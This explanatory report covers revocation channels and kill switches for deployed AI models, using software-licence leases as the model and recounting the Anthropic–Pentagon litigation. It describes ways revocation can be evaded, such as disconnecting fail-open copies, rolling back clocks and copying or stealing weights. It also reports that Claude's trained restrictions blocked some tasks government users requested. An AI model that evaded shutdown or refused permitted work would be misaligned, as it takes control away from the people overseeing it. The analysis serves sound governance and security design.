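# Remote kill switches for deployed AI models: what software licensing teaches, and how to secure the revocation channel

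## How software can be switched off from a distance

A remote kill switch lets someone stop a program or a machine from a distance. Software vendors have long built them into licensed products. The customer's copy runs only while the vendor's permission lasts, and the vendor can end that permission over a network. Lawmakers now want something similar for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems, and a bill that reached the US Congress in July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) discusses both measures and objects to the vocabulary. Perez argues that a switch is only a device, and that stopping something also requires a person with the authority to do it and evidence that justifies it.

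*Revocation* is withdrawing permission to use software that is already deployed. The *revocation channel* consists of the servers, keys, messages, people and client code involved in renewing or withdrawing that permission.

### A refused renewal

Suppose a hospital runs a licensed program on its own computers to sort X-ray images by urgency. At two o'clock every night, the program sends the hospital's customer number and the program's version to a computer at the vendor, called the *verification server*. This periodic request is a *check-in*. If the account is in order, the server returns a permission that is valid for three days.

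At two o'clock on Monday morning, the server refuses to renew the program's permission. The radiologists notice nothing, because Sunday's permission is valid for two more days. It expires at two on Wednesday morning, and the program stops accepting images.

A *lease* is a permission that lapses after a fixed time unless someone renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea as a way to keep copies of files consistent across a network. In its example, a workstation takes a ten-second lease on a file. During that time it can reopen the file without contacting the server, but afterwards it has to check with the server first. If the workstation crashes or drops off the network, the server can wait for the lease to run out and then change the file without reaching the workstation. Similarly, a software vendor can let a customer's lease run out even when it cannot reach the customer.

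In the hospital's arrangement, the *lease length* (L) is three days and the *renewal interval* (R) is one day. A check-in can also work without a network. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for licensing AI chips, allows for manually handled requests and for licences delivered on physical media.

### Four ways to stop a deployed copy

Besides refusing the renewal, the vendor could have sent a *stop order*, an instruction to the copy to stop running before its lease expires. It could also have written an expiry date into the copy before shipping it, or cut off a service that the copy depends on, such as an online library of reference images. All four methods would look much the same to a radiologist, but they differ in how fast they act and what the holder of the copy can do to prevent them.

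A stop order can work within seconds, but a firewall rule or an unplugged cable can block it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a study of chips that could enforce rules on AI computing, concludes that refusing to renew a time-limited licence is the only reliable remote off switch, because the owner of a device ultimately controls which messages reach it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, follows the same reasoning and proposes a dead man's switch, a device that halts unless someone keeps authorising it. A counter inside the chip starts at zero, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with every operation. The chip stops when the counter returns to zero, so blocking the vendor's messages does not keep it running.

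That argument assumes an owner who resists. A hospital that learns its image sorter is missing fractures will want the program off, and a stop order on Monday morning is better than waiting for the lease to expire on Wednesday. The two methods work well together because the order quickly shuts off the program for cooperative customers, and the lease eventually shuts it off for the rest.

A shorter lease also speeds up revocation. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system for controlling AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf, in which the software checks a kill switch before authorising each action. Revocation then takes effect at the agent's next action. In Gray and Cheriton's terms this is a lease of length zero and, as they described, every operation has to wait for a check. The check must therefore be very fast, and the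 agent cannot work at all when it cannot reach the switch.

Software with a built-in expiry date can switch itself off without a network connection or any further decision by the vendor, so there is no server for an attacker to seize or a storm to knock out. But the vendor has to choose the date before knowing whether anything will go wrong, and cannot bring it forward afterwards. The software also relies on a clock, which the owner of an ordinary computer can set back. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chip licences that don't need a clock because they run out after a set amount of computation.

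A provider can cut off a service that a program needs without relying on any code in the holder's copy, so the holder cannot prevent the cutoff by tampering with that copy. This disables the program only as long as it cannot do without the service or get it elsewhere. A dependency can also create such a switch unintentionally. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers chips that confirm their location by exchanging signals with a trusted computer nearby, and notes that the computer's operator could disable a particular chip by not answering its signals. Finding out who can stop a program therefore requires checking everything it depends on, as well as its licence.

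### When no answer comes

Suppose that on Monday morning the hospital's program receives no reply. The vendor's server may be down, a digger may have cut the hospital's line, or the hospital's own administrator may have blocked the vendor's address. The hospital's copy cannot distinguish between these cases. If it cannot reach the server before its lease expires, a *fail-closed* copy stops, while a *fail-open* copy keeps running.

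The older term "fail-safe" is ambiguous. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives it two meanings, which it calls opposing design alternatives. A fail-safe system may be one that protects its security when it fails, even if something gets damaged, or one that protects people and property, even if security suffers. If the connection is lost, the safe outcome for the hospital's vendor may be a locked program, but for a patient in the emergency department it is a working one.

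If a copy fails open, meaning that it keeps running when it receives no reply, a customer who expects renewal to be refused can disconnect it and keep using it. The lease then loses its one advantage over a stop order.

Shirey uses the term *fail-soft* for an option between the two, in which a system shuts down only its non-essential functions. The hospital's program might keep displaying images it has already sorted but stop accepting new ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* likewise allows for a chip that drops to reduced capacity when its licence expires.

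### How a copy recognises a genuine message

Anyone able to imitate the verification server could grant free permissions or send false stop orders. Digital signatures prevent this. The vendor generates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the *private key* secret and signs each message with it, and it puts the *public key* in every copy of the software, which uses it to check the signature. A technician who extracts the public key from the program still can't use it to sign new messages. Petrie relies on the same arrangement, so the chip stores no secret for an attacker to extract.

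The signature covers the exact content of the message, so the message must specify what it permits. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a licence as a signed message that specifies one chip and the amount of computing it may do. Chips with different identity numbers reject the licence, so it can't unlock other machines. The chip also sends a fresh random number with each request and accepts only a licence signed for that number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old licence.

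A valid signature proves that someone used the private key, but not that they were entitled to use it or had a good reason. A *threshold signature* is valid only if a set number of key holders take part, such as three of five, which makes it harder for a thief or an angry employee to act alone.

A skilled person can also remove the signature check, because it is code on the hospital's computer. With *remote attestation*, a chip supplies cryptographic evidence of which hardware and software are running, so the vendor can check whether the program is still the one it shipped.

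### Model weights and hosted models

Unlike the hospital's program, an AI model is essentially a set of numbers, called its *model weights*. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a statute from an archive of AI laws, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A large model has many billions of weights. They are data, like a recording, and contain no instructions that could check a licence, so any check has to be in the software or hardware that runs them. Anyone with a usable copy and enough computing power can run the model with other software that makes no such check.

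Most people who use AI never hold the weights. They send requests over a network to a *hosted model*, which runs on servers controlled by its developer or a cloud partner. If the hospital's image sorter worked this way, the vendor would need no lease, because it could reject the hospital's next image. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the operator of a hosted model can still do: monitor, slow down or revoke its use, and patch or retire the model.

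A developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download gives all of that up, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that users can copy the model, alter it and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see it. They also train it further, compress it or merge it with other models, and publish the results, which others alter again.

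The word "deployed" does not show this difference. The California statute uses "deploy" both for making a model available to a third party for use and for making it available for copying or modification. Whether anyone can still revoke a deployed model depends on which kind of access the third party received.

### One customer, one version or every copy

The vendor can revoke access for one customer, one version, or every copy. To cut off one customer, because of an unpaid bill or suspected misuse, it sets the verification server to refuse that customer number. To withdraw a faulty version, it refuses every check-in with that version number, so all hospitals running that version lose the program while those on a newer release keep it. To revoke all copies, it stops issuing leases.

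Ansari (2026) makes similar distinctions for hosted models in *Beyond Training*. A provider can limit how many requests a customer makes, suspend that customer, retire one version of a model after notice, or shut down the entire platform. Ansari found partial versions of these procedures at all four large providers in the study. The procedures work against ordinary users, but only if the company running the service cooperates.

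How precisely a vendor can switch off software depends on the information its server has. The server can reject check-ins from a particular customer or version because each check-in includes that information. If an order covers a group that the vendor cannot identify from its records, the vendor must either disobey the order or cut off people outside that group.

A vendor can stop every fail-closed copy of its software by no longer issuing leases. A failure of the server that issues them can also stop every copy, because in both cases the copies receive no new leases.

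### Wrongful and failed shutdown

A *wrongful shutdown* is a stop caused by an error, an outage, an attack or an unauthorised order. A *failed shutdown* is a legitimate revocation that leaves its target running. Perez describes both risks with an escalator's stop button. People may not press it when someone is caught in the steps, or someone may press it for no reason and throw the riders off balance. Nuclear weapons pose a similar problem, which Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma, according to War on the Rocks. The weapons should always launch on a lawful order and never without one. Petrie writes that an off switch in a chip, likewise, has to prevent unauthorised use without giving an attacker a way to block legitimate use.

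Nearly every setting in the hospital's system reduces one error and increases the other.

| Design choice | What becomes less likely | What becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| A lease of thirty days instead of three | An outage stops the program | A revoked copy runs on for weeks |
| Fail-open instead of fail-closed | A broken connection stops the program | A customer escapes revocation by disconnecting |
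| A stop order needs three of five signatures | One rogue employee stops every hospital | An urgent order comes too late |
| A renewal needs three of five signatures | A thief with one key renews a revoked copy | Three absent key holders stop every hospital |

The last two rows both require three people to act, but with opposite results. Under a stop order, nothing stops until three people act. A lease needs three people to keep the software running, so if only two act, every copy stops when its lease ends. A vendor that adds signatures to guard against abuse has to know whether its system uses stop orders or leases.

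Some measures ease the trade-off between wrongful and failed shutdowns. A second verification server in another city makes an outage less likely without letting a revoked copy run any longer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a baseline of harmless computation that a chip may always perform, even without a licence, so that an owner who is wrongly refused one can still use the chip for some work. The baseline adds a small risk of failed shutdown, because the chip's maker could not reliably force owners to install a fix if it turned out to contain a loophole.

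The two errors also differ in how reversible they are. The vendor can restore a wrongly stopped program within minutes by issuing a new lease, but cannot give back the hours that a patient with a brain bleed spent waiting for a scan to reach the front of the queue. If revocation failed because someone had already copied the weights to a machine that never checks in, refusing to renew the lease later will not stop that copy either.

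## What can be revoked, depending on where the model runs

A vendor planning for revocation should first list every machine that runs a copy of its model and who controls each one. Controlling a machine means being able to start and stop its programs, change its files and cut its network connection. Whoever controls the machine can stop the model, and can usually prevent anyone else from stopping it.

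Suppose the hospital's vendor rebuilds its image sorter around an AI model and sells it in several forms. Some hospitals send their images to the vendor's own servers, and others reach the model through a cloud company. A military hospital installs it on a network with no outside connection. Rural doctors carry a smaller version on their phones, and the vendor has published the weights of an early version for researchers. If the vendor then discovers a dangerous fault, its options differ in each case. The speeds below are rough.

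| Where the copy runs | Who controls the machine | What the vendor can use | How fast it works | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's servers | The vendor | Customer accounts and credentials, the serving software | Seconds to minutes | Answers already delivered |
| A cloud partner's servers | The cloud company | The partner's controls, the contract with the partner | Minutes if the partner cooperates, otherwise as long as the contract allows | Answers already delivered, the partner's stored weights |
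| A customer's own or isolated network | The customer | The contract, plus a lease or decryption key if the vendor built one in | When the lease ends, or when the customer agrees to stop | The whole working model, if it has no lease or key |
| Consumer devices | The owner and, in part, the device's maker | App updates, removal from the app store, a lease | Hours to weeks, as devices connect | Copies on devices that stay offline or that owners have altered |
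| Anywhere, from published weights | Anyone with a copy | Takedown requests, limits on hosting, licence terms | Days for a download page, never for existing copies | Every copy already downloaded |

### Hosted models

When a model runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can cut off one customer by rejecting that customer's *credentials*, the password or secret key that identifies the sender of a request. It can also withdraw a version from everyone by changing the *serving software*, the program that loads the weights and runs each request through them. Neither requires the customer's help. The two Claude models suspended in June 2026 were hosted models.

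The hospital keeps the answers it has already received. A customer with enough of them can train another model to imitate the first, and the imitation will still work after the vendor closes the account. A banned customer may also open an account under another name or buy access from a reseller, so the vendor's list should include the routes to each machine.

When a cloud partner hosts the model, it also stores the weights, and the hospital may have its account with the partner. Unless the vendor has access to the partner's controls, it has to ask the partner to cut the hospital off. The vendor's contract with the partner should therefore specify who handles such requests at night, how quickly they must act and whether they may refuse. The partner can also stop the model without asking the vendor, so it is part of the revocation channel even if nobody planned it.

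### Copies on a customer's network

A vendor that installs its model on a customer's network hands over a working copy. It can sue a customer who keeps using the model after permission ends, but a lawsuit does not itself stop the model from running. Any technical means of revocation, such as a lease or encrypted weights that need a key from the vendor, has to be in place before delivery. Otherwise the vendor can only withhold the next version while the old one keeps running.

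In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense went to court over what a developer can do in this position. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using a special version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

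In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised on March 3.

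Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote in the Pentagon's risk assessment that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. According to a government court filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, Anthropic might do so if it felt its "red lines" were being crossed.

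Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. The district court found no sign that Anthropic had done anything to stop the contractor's use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

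### Anthropic's reply

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, wrote in a March 20 court filing that the company "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'" (*Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). He said Anthropic staff could not log in to a military system to change or disable a model, and could not see what military users typed. They could supply an update only if both the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, approved it.

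Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that Anthropic made the same argument about classified networks in April, in a 96-page filing to a federal appeals court in Washington. According to Axios' *Anthropic*, the company also pointed out that the Pentagon can test each model before deploying it.

Ramasamy's evidence, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised it, explains why Anthropic had so little control. A deployed Claude model is static, so Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test the replacement before approving it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing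 the ban on surveillance and autonomous warfare, which existed only in the contract.

All this came from an Anthropic executive, and the court did not inspect the systems itself. But the Pentagon, which had access to them and strong reason to look for a back door, offered no evidence of one.

The government also changed its argument. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he left out that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that the department was worried Anthropic might deliver a new version it had secretly sabotaged, and that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

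A supplier could do that without any kill switch, because the customer would install the sabotaged version itself. The customer can defend itself by testing each new version and keeping the old one until the new one passes. A fault that appears only in rare circumstances could still go undetected.

### How the courts ruled

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation challenged there (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Its judges weighed one company's financial losses against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department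 of War*).

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue concerned an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. She read it as covering covert acts and hacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also treated it as undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model.

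The America First Policy Institute, a policy group, disagreed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the vendor of a mission-critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. That objection applies even when the vendor's only control is a contract clause.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government under a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority read the definition to cover the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority did not think the lack of a kill switch settled the matter, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. They wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

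The majority also worried that Claude might refuse some tasks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that restrictions Anthropic builds into the model had more than once blocked tasks that government users asked for. The opinion raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (quoted in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

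A trained refusal is different from a remote shutdown. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Refusals learned in training are part of the weights, so they work even on a network with no outside connection. Nobody outside that network can trigger them on command, and the developer cannot remove them from outside. A customer worried about sudden stops therefore needs to know what the model will refuse to do, as well as who can shut it off.

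Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", and concluded that the word means deliberate, deceptive subversion. On that reading, it would not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

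### The missing switch as a selling point

Anthropic told the Pentagon that the lack of a kill switch made Claude safer to rely on. The EU's AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are meant to provide the opposite assurance, that someone can stop a system. One copy can provide both assurances if the customer holds the switch. The Pentagon, for example, could always stop using Claude without Anthropic's help.

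Other agencies acted quickly after Trump's order on February 27. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day, and the Department of Homeland Security's leaders told staff to set up firewall blocks. Lin found that eight civilian agencies had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most of them within hours. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove them. Hegseth had said Anthropic would keep providing its services for those six months to allow a "seamless transition" to another supplier. An organisation can switch a model off within hours and still need months to replace it, so a shutdown plan also has to cover the replacement.

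If a regulator wants to stop a copy that the customer wants to keep running, someone other than the customer must hold a switch. The vendor then cannot promise the customer that nobody outside its organization can turn the model off. The vendor should tell the customer and the regulator which copies have such a switch and who can use it. If a copy on an isolated network has no such switch, the vendor should record that it cannot revoke that copy.

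That record should also list the cloud company. In March the Pentagon told the court that it was working with cloud providers to make sure Anthropic's leaders could not change Claude on their own. Such an arrangement stops the developer from acting alone, but the people who administer the cloud servers can presumably still shut them down.

### Consumer devices

The rural doctors' phones are easier to reach than an isolated network, since most go online every day. The vendor can send an update that deletes the model or makes the app refuse to load it. It can also withdraw the app from the app store, which prevents new installations but normally leaves existing ones in place. Some phone makers can disable an installed app remotely, but the vendor needs their cooperation.

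An update reaches a phone only when the phone goes online, and some owners turn updates off. A lease in the app would eventually stop the model on phones that stay offline, but it would not stop a copy that a skilled owner has extracted from the app.

### Published and stolen weights

Once a vendor has published a model's weights, deleting the original file does not remove the copies others have downloaded. The vendor cannot list everyone who has a copy, because anyone who downloads the weights can pass them on.

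Theft creates the same problem. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. A ten-gigabit connection at full speed can copy that in about eleven minutes, and the vendor may not notice for weeks. Fewer people hold stolen weights than published ones, at least at first, so police who identify the thief may be able to seize the computer, but they cannot show that no other copy exists. Encryption protects the weights only if the thief did not also get the key.

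In March 2023, someone posted the weights of LLaMA on a file-sharing network. Meta had been giving the model only to approved researchers. It asked websites to remove copies, but people could still get the weights from one another. Takedowns like this keep a model from casual users by making it harder to find, but they do not stop anyone who is determined to get it or already has it.

Limits on hosting can be more effective against a large model. The weights of the 800-gigabyte model alone would fill ten AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it. Cloud companies can refuse to run a model that its developer has withdrawn, but they have to recognise it first. They can compare a file's digital fingerprint with that of the withdrawn model, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Limits on hosting don't stop people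 from running small models, because eight billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, take up four gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop.

A vendor may also hope to withdraw legal permission to use its weights. Hospitals and other law-abiding organisations would probably comply, but the licence has to allow it. Many developers publish models under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable.

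### Blocking an agent's credentials

An AI agent needs access to other systems as well as a model. If the hospital uses one to book follow-up scans and email patients about them, the agent needs credentials for the booking system and an email account. Salesforce, which sells customer relationship management software, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials.

Blocking an agent's credentials works wherever the model runs, because the system the agent is trying to use, such as a booking system, enforces the block. An agent built on published or stolen weights is locked out just like one that uses a hosted model. The block protects only systems that require credentials and whose owners agree to enforce it. It does not stop the agent from reading public websites or writing harmful code for whoever runs it.

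Blocking an agent's credentials leaves its program and model running. If an administrator blocks the booking login at ten o'clock, the agent may keep trying to book scans and failing. It can still email patients, because the email account has separate credentials. The booking system may even keep letting it in for a while, because many services issue a temporary pass at login and do not check the account again until the pass expires. An agent with a one-hour pass issued at 9:55 could go on booking until 10:55.

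The bookings the agent made earlier stay in place, and so do any tasks it has scheduled or handed to other agents with their own credentials. To stop all of this, the administrator has to cancel every credential and pass, end the program on the machine where it runs, and review what the agent has already booked, scheduled or delegated.

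## How commercial software checks its licence

Once a program runs on a customer's computer, the vendor can rely only on the checks it built in before delivery. Makers of office, design and engineering software have used such checks for decades and publish many of the details, including how long a copy keeps working after it loses contact with the licence server.

### Activation on one machine

The simplest method requires the computer to connect to the vendor only once. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, offers it to organisations that restrict internet access. The first time someone opens the program, it sends Adobe an identifier for the computer, and Adobe returns a signed licence for that machine. The licence is valid offline until the contract's anniversary, according to the reseller SoftwareOne. Once the licence is stored on the computer, an administrator can move the machine to a secure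 site.

The program still tries to reach Adobe at random intervals. If it can't, it uses the stored licence, according to Adobe's *Feature Restricted Licensing*. The program therefore keeps working until the licence expires, even if an administrator blocks Adobe's address.

Microchip's *LICENSE Line* documents RLM, a licensing system in which the signature covers all the licence data and the machine's identifier. This prevents a customer from moving the licence to another computer.

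### Licence files for machines without a network

Adobe's *Isolated Feature Restricted Licensing* describes how to license computers that can't make even one connection. The administrator runs an Adobe tool to generate an activation code for each computer, enters the codes on Adobe's administration website, and receives a licence package to install on those computers.

Adobe also created a looser offline licence that works on any number of machines. Programs with this licence never check in, and Adobe acknowledged in 2020 that it therefore could not accurately count the copies in use. The licence continues for a 30-day grace period after the contract ends. The user sees a daily warning during the last seven days, and then the program stops.

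When a program with this licence starts, it looks up an internet address that contains a code for the licence and the time. On an isolated network, the lookup does not reach Adobe. If the computer is online, Adobe receives the lookup and can work out which organisation used an offline licence on a connected machine. The program runs either way. Adobe can raise the matter with the customer but cannot cancel the licence early. A customer who breaks the terms one month into a one-year contract could keep the software for another twelve months, counting the grace period.

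### Shared licence servers

An engineering firm with 200 employees may need only ten copies of an expensive design program at a time. FlexNet Publisher, a licensing system that vendors build into their products, lets the firm buy ten *seats* and share them through a licence server that the firm runs itself.

The vendor sends the firm a licence file. Revenera's *Publisher-Defined Required Keywords* lists six required fields for each licence in the file: the feature, the vendor's server program, the version, the expiry date, the number of seats and a signature. If someone changes ten seats to a hundred, the signature no longer matches.

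When an engineer opens the design program, it contacts the licence server's manager program. The manager passes the request to the *vendor daemon*, a background program supplied by the design program's vendor (PTC, *Using the License Server Manager*). The daemon grants a seat if one is free. If all ten seats are in use, the next engineer has to wait until a colleague closes the program.

After a crash or power failure, a seat can stay checked out with nobody using it. Autodesk's *About Network License Timeout* describes a setting that returns idle seats to the server. The shortest idle time an administrator can choose in FlexNet is normally 15 minutes, according to Revenera's *Timeout Functionality Explained*. The chipmaker NVIDIA has a similar problem with virtual machines, simulated computers that customers start and stop many times a day. If one does not shut down cleanly, its seat stays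 taken for seven days by default. NVIDIA (2025) recommends a shorter lease for customers who run out of seats.

An engineer who needs the program on a building site can borrow a seat. While the laptop is still on the firm's network, the engineer chooses a return date and opens the program, which saves the borrowing details to the laptop. The server marks the seat as taken. On the return date, the borrowing details stop working and the server puts the seat back in the pool. Revenera's *License Borrowing with BORROW* explains that the two machines don't need to contact each other or synchronise their clocks for this to happen.

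Revenera gives the default maximum borrowing period as 168 hours, or one week. A vendor can let engineers return seats early, but the server can't take a seat back from a laptop it can't reach. If the firm dismisses an engineer on the second day, the borrowed copy can keep running for five more days.

### A subscription from installation to disablement

A Microsoft 365 subscription relies on regular check-ins with Microsoft. Suppose a hospital hires a secretary who needs Word and Excel. An administrator assigns the secretary a licence, which covers five desktop computers, five tablets and five phones. The secretary installs the programs on a laptop and signs in.

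Microsoft lists five items that the laptop sends during activation: a token from the sign-in that identifies the user, an identifier for that installation, the computer's name, its hardware ID and the hospital's customer number. After that, the laptop checks in daily and sends only the installation's identifier and the customer number. Both exchanges use an encrypted connection. At each check-in, Microsoft's servers verify the subscription and extend the product key on the laptop.

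A year later the secretary leaves and the administrator removes the licence. At the next check-in, the programs on the laptop switch to what Microsoft calls reduced functionality mode. The secretary can still open and print documents but can't edit them or create new ones. A banner has a reactivation button that opens a sign-in page, but signing in restores editing and creation only if the account has a licence.

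Removing the licence takes longer to have an effect if the laptop is offline. The programs keep all their functions for 30 days after the last successful check-in, so a secretary who disconnects the laptop just before the administrator removes the licence gets nearly a month of extra use. In lease terms, L is 30 days and R is one day. The hospital can switch on extended offline access, which raises L to 180 days. Microsoft then shows the user a notice when 15 days remain.

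When the subscription version of Photoshop starts, it contacts Adobe's licence server and receives instructions for that launch, according to ClickOneTwo's *Adobe Desktop Licensing*, a primer for administrators. The instructions may allow every feature, add a warning that a trial is about to end, or make the program offer a renewal and quit if the user declines. The computer saves the instructions in the protected store where it keeps passwords, and Photoshop uses the saved copy when it can't reach Adobe's server.

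According to Adobe's *Internet connectivity, offline grace period, and reminders*, a customer with an annual plan who stays offline sees a first reminder after 30 days and can dismiss it for another 30. From day 99 the reminder appears daily, and after day 129 Photoshop opens offline one last time. Customers who pay month to month get a grace period of 30 days instead of 99.

### Renewal by the customer's own server

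Microsoft 365 does not work on computers with no internet connection at all. For those, Microsoft recommends a different edition of Office and an older activation method, the Key Management Service (KMS), which also activates Windows in large organisations. A hospital, for example, sets up a KMS host on its own network and activates it with a key from Microsoft. The hospital's computers then renew their activation with that host, without contacting Microsoft.

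A computer activated through Microsoft's Key Management Services (KMS) stays activated for 180 days and tries to renew every seven days. When it contacts the KMS host, the host adds the computer's identifier to a count of recent requests and returns the total. The computer activates only if the total reaches a minimum, which Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning* gives as 25 for desktop computers and five for servers. A clinic with 20 desktop computers and no servers could not activate any of them. The minimum presumably keeps people from using an organisation's key at home.

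A computer that fails to activate tries again every two hours, according to Microsoft's *KMS Activation Timing and Discovery for Volume Activation*. Its activation lapses only after it misses 25 weekly renewals and all the retries in between. Versions of Windows before 8.1 then allowed another 30 days. The penalty is mild, because the computer keeps working. NC State's *Windows Activation*, a guide for the university's staff and students, mentions a desktop message that Windows is not activated.

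KMS is useful for isolated networks because it needs no outside connection for months or years. But Microsoft has given up most of its control over renewal, so it would have to ask the hospital to stop an individual computer there.

### Protecting the clock

A lease that runs for days or months relies on the computer's clock, which the customer controls. FlexNet's software for individual devices stores the latest time it has recorded and reports an error if the clock later shows an earlier time. According to IBM, the main FlexNet system also checks the dates on operating system files. A file dated later than the clock's current time suggests that someone has set the clock back.

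These checks can lock out honest customers. Polar Instruments' *Clock surfing can break your license* describes a customer whose entire department lost access to its circuit design software. The supplier of a batch of new computers had installed everything with the date set a year ahead. When the date was corrected, every machine appeared to have gone back in time. Polar warns that in many such cases the only remedy is to erase the disk and reinstall everything.

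Revenera describes an easier fix for its device software, in which a new response from the licence server resets the stored time. Without that response, the error lasts until the real date catches up with the stored one. An AI developer that uses the same check should therefore have a way to deliver the response to isolated customers, perhaps on a memory stick. Otherwise a wrong date could shut down a hospital's image sorter for a year.

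### Remote lock and wipe

Employers can also lock or erase a lost laptop or phone through *device management*, software that lets an administrator control many machines from one console. When the employer enrols a device, the device typically receives a digital certificate that proves its identity to the management server. If someone reports the device missing, the administrator selects it in the console and sends a command to lock or erase it.

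On many systems, the server then sends a short notification that prompts the device to connect. The device opens an encrypted connection, checks the server's certificate, collects the order and carries it out, possibly without warning the user. A lock leaves the data in place and requires a passcode. A full wipe restores the factory settings, while a selective wipe removes only the employer's apps and files.

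Remote wipe is a stop order, so it has no effect on a device that stays offline. The server holds the order until the device connects.

Unlike a licence check, a wipe can delete a model's weights, though only the copy on that device. An intruder who takes over the console could wipe every device the employer manages.

### What the checks are for

The published intervals show how much delay commercial vendors accept.

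| Product | How often it tries to renew | How long it works without contact | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Daily | 30 days, or 180 with extended offline access | Users can only view and print |
| Windows activated through KMS | Every 7 days | 180 days | A message says Windows is not activated |
| Adobe Creative Cloud, annual plan | Every 30 days | 129 days | One last launch, then the program won't open offline |
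| A borrowed FlexNet seat | When the user borrows again | Up to 7 days by default | The borrowed copy stops |
| Adobe's offline licence | Never | Until the contract ends, plus 30 days | The program stops |

Some vendors let the customer choose the interval. GE's *Modifying Lease Expiry Period* explains how administrators can set the lease on its industrial software to anywhere from 7 to 54 days, so a customer planning to stop paying could choose 54.

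These terms make sense if most customers intend to pay. A business may install a program on too many computers because nobody kept count, or forget to renew. A reminder or a refused seat is enough to correct either mistake. Microsoft even lets a user activate Microsoft 365 on an eleventh device, and deactivates the one that has gone unused the longest.

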